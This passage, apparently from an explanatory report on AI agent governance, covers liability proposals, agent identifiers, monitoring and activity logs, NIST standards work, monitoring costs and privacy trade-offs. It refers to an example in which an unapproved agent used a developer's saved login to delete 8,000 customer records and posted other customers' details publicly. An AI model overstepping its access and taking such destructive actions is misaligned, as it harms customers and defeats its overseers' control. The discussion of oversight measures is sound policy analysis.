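Representative Lori Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was not law by early December either.

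### Identifying the agent

Liability depends on evidence. In the example, the database's log shows only the developer's user account, and the managers don't know which program issued the commands or which company supplied it.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed three ways to make agents easier to trace:

- **Agent identifiers** tell others that they are dealing with an agent, and can say which one it is and who is responsible for it.
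- **Real-time monitoring** looks for dangerous or forbidden actions while the agent works, so that someone can intervene.
- **Activity logs** record what the agent received and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

Their follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), describes shared systems that could support these measures. One would bind an agent's identity to a person or company. Another would give agents a separate channel to an online service, so the service could limit or shut off agents without affecting people. The paper also proposes ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

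With such a system, the shop could give an approved agent its own identifier, tied to the developer and to one task. The database would check the identifier, let the agent read the records and mark possible duplicates, and block any deletion until a person had approved the list.

An unapproved agent avoids all this by using the developer's saved login, which the database accepts without an identifier. Identifiers can control such agents only if the developer's login is no longer enough for dangerous actions. For example, the shop could require a new confirmation on a phone before anyone deletes more than 100 customer records. That would have interrupted this agent, and the shop could set it up without waiting for a standard.

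Standards for AI agents are still at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST announced an initiative to work on them, and its cybersecurity center asked for comments on how organizations could identify agents, authorize their actions and keep records of them. This work should help employers that give their agents identities, as Microsoft does with Scout, more than employers that don't know they have any agents.

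#### Privacy, cost and power

Providers can more easily see unapproved agents because the commands come from their models. But the provider in the example couldn't tell whether the subscriber owned the database, worked for someone who did, or was testing with invented customers. Warning the employer would mean identifying it and reporting what an individual had done on a private account, which many subscribers would see as spying.

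A full log of the agent's session would contain the customer records the agent had read, so the shop would have another copy to protect. It could also show a manager what the developer did minute by minute. A shorter log with the time, account, command type and number of records affected would reveal less. It would show that 8,000 records had disappeared, but perhaps not why the agent treated them as duplicates.

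Monitoring can be expensive even when it is accurate. If a provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, people have 10,000 false alarms to check. At five minutes each, that takes

10,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 833 hours a day

or the work of about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. A large provider could afford this, or have a second model do most of the checking. A volunteer project could not.

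Chan and co-authors acknowledge that visibility could concentrate power as well as threaten privacy. If banks, code repositories and online shops accepted only agents with identifiers from a few large companies, those companies could decide who may build an agent. OpenClaw users who run their own model might lose access to services even if they had done nothing wrong. Several independent issuers and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but more issuers would also give a careless operator more places to get an identifier.

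Agents that run outside any large provider's systems are the hardest to cover. *Visibility into AI Agents* considers whether companies that rent out computing power, or online services that agents connect to, could apply the measures instead. If the model runs on the developer's own laptop, only the online services could do so. In the example, the repository host could scan new files for customer data and withhold the one the agent posted, whichever model wrote it.

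Undoing the agent's actions would solve only half of the shop's problem. A recent backup would restore the 8,000 deleted records within hours. The repository host could take down the file with the other 2,000 customers' details, but it could not remove copies that strangers had already made.
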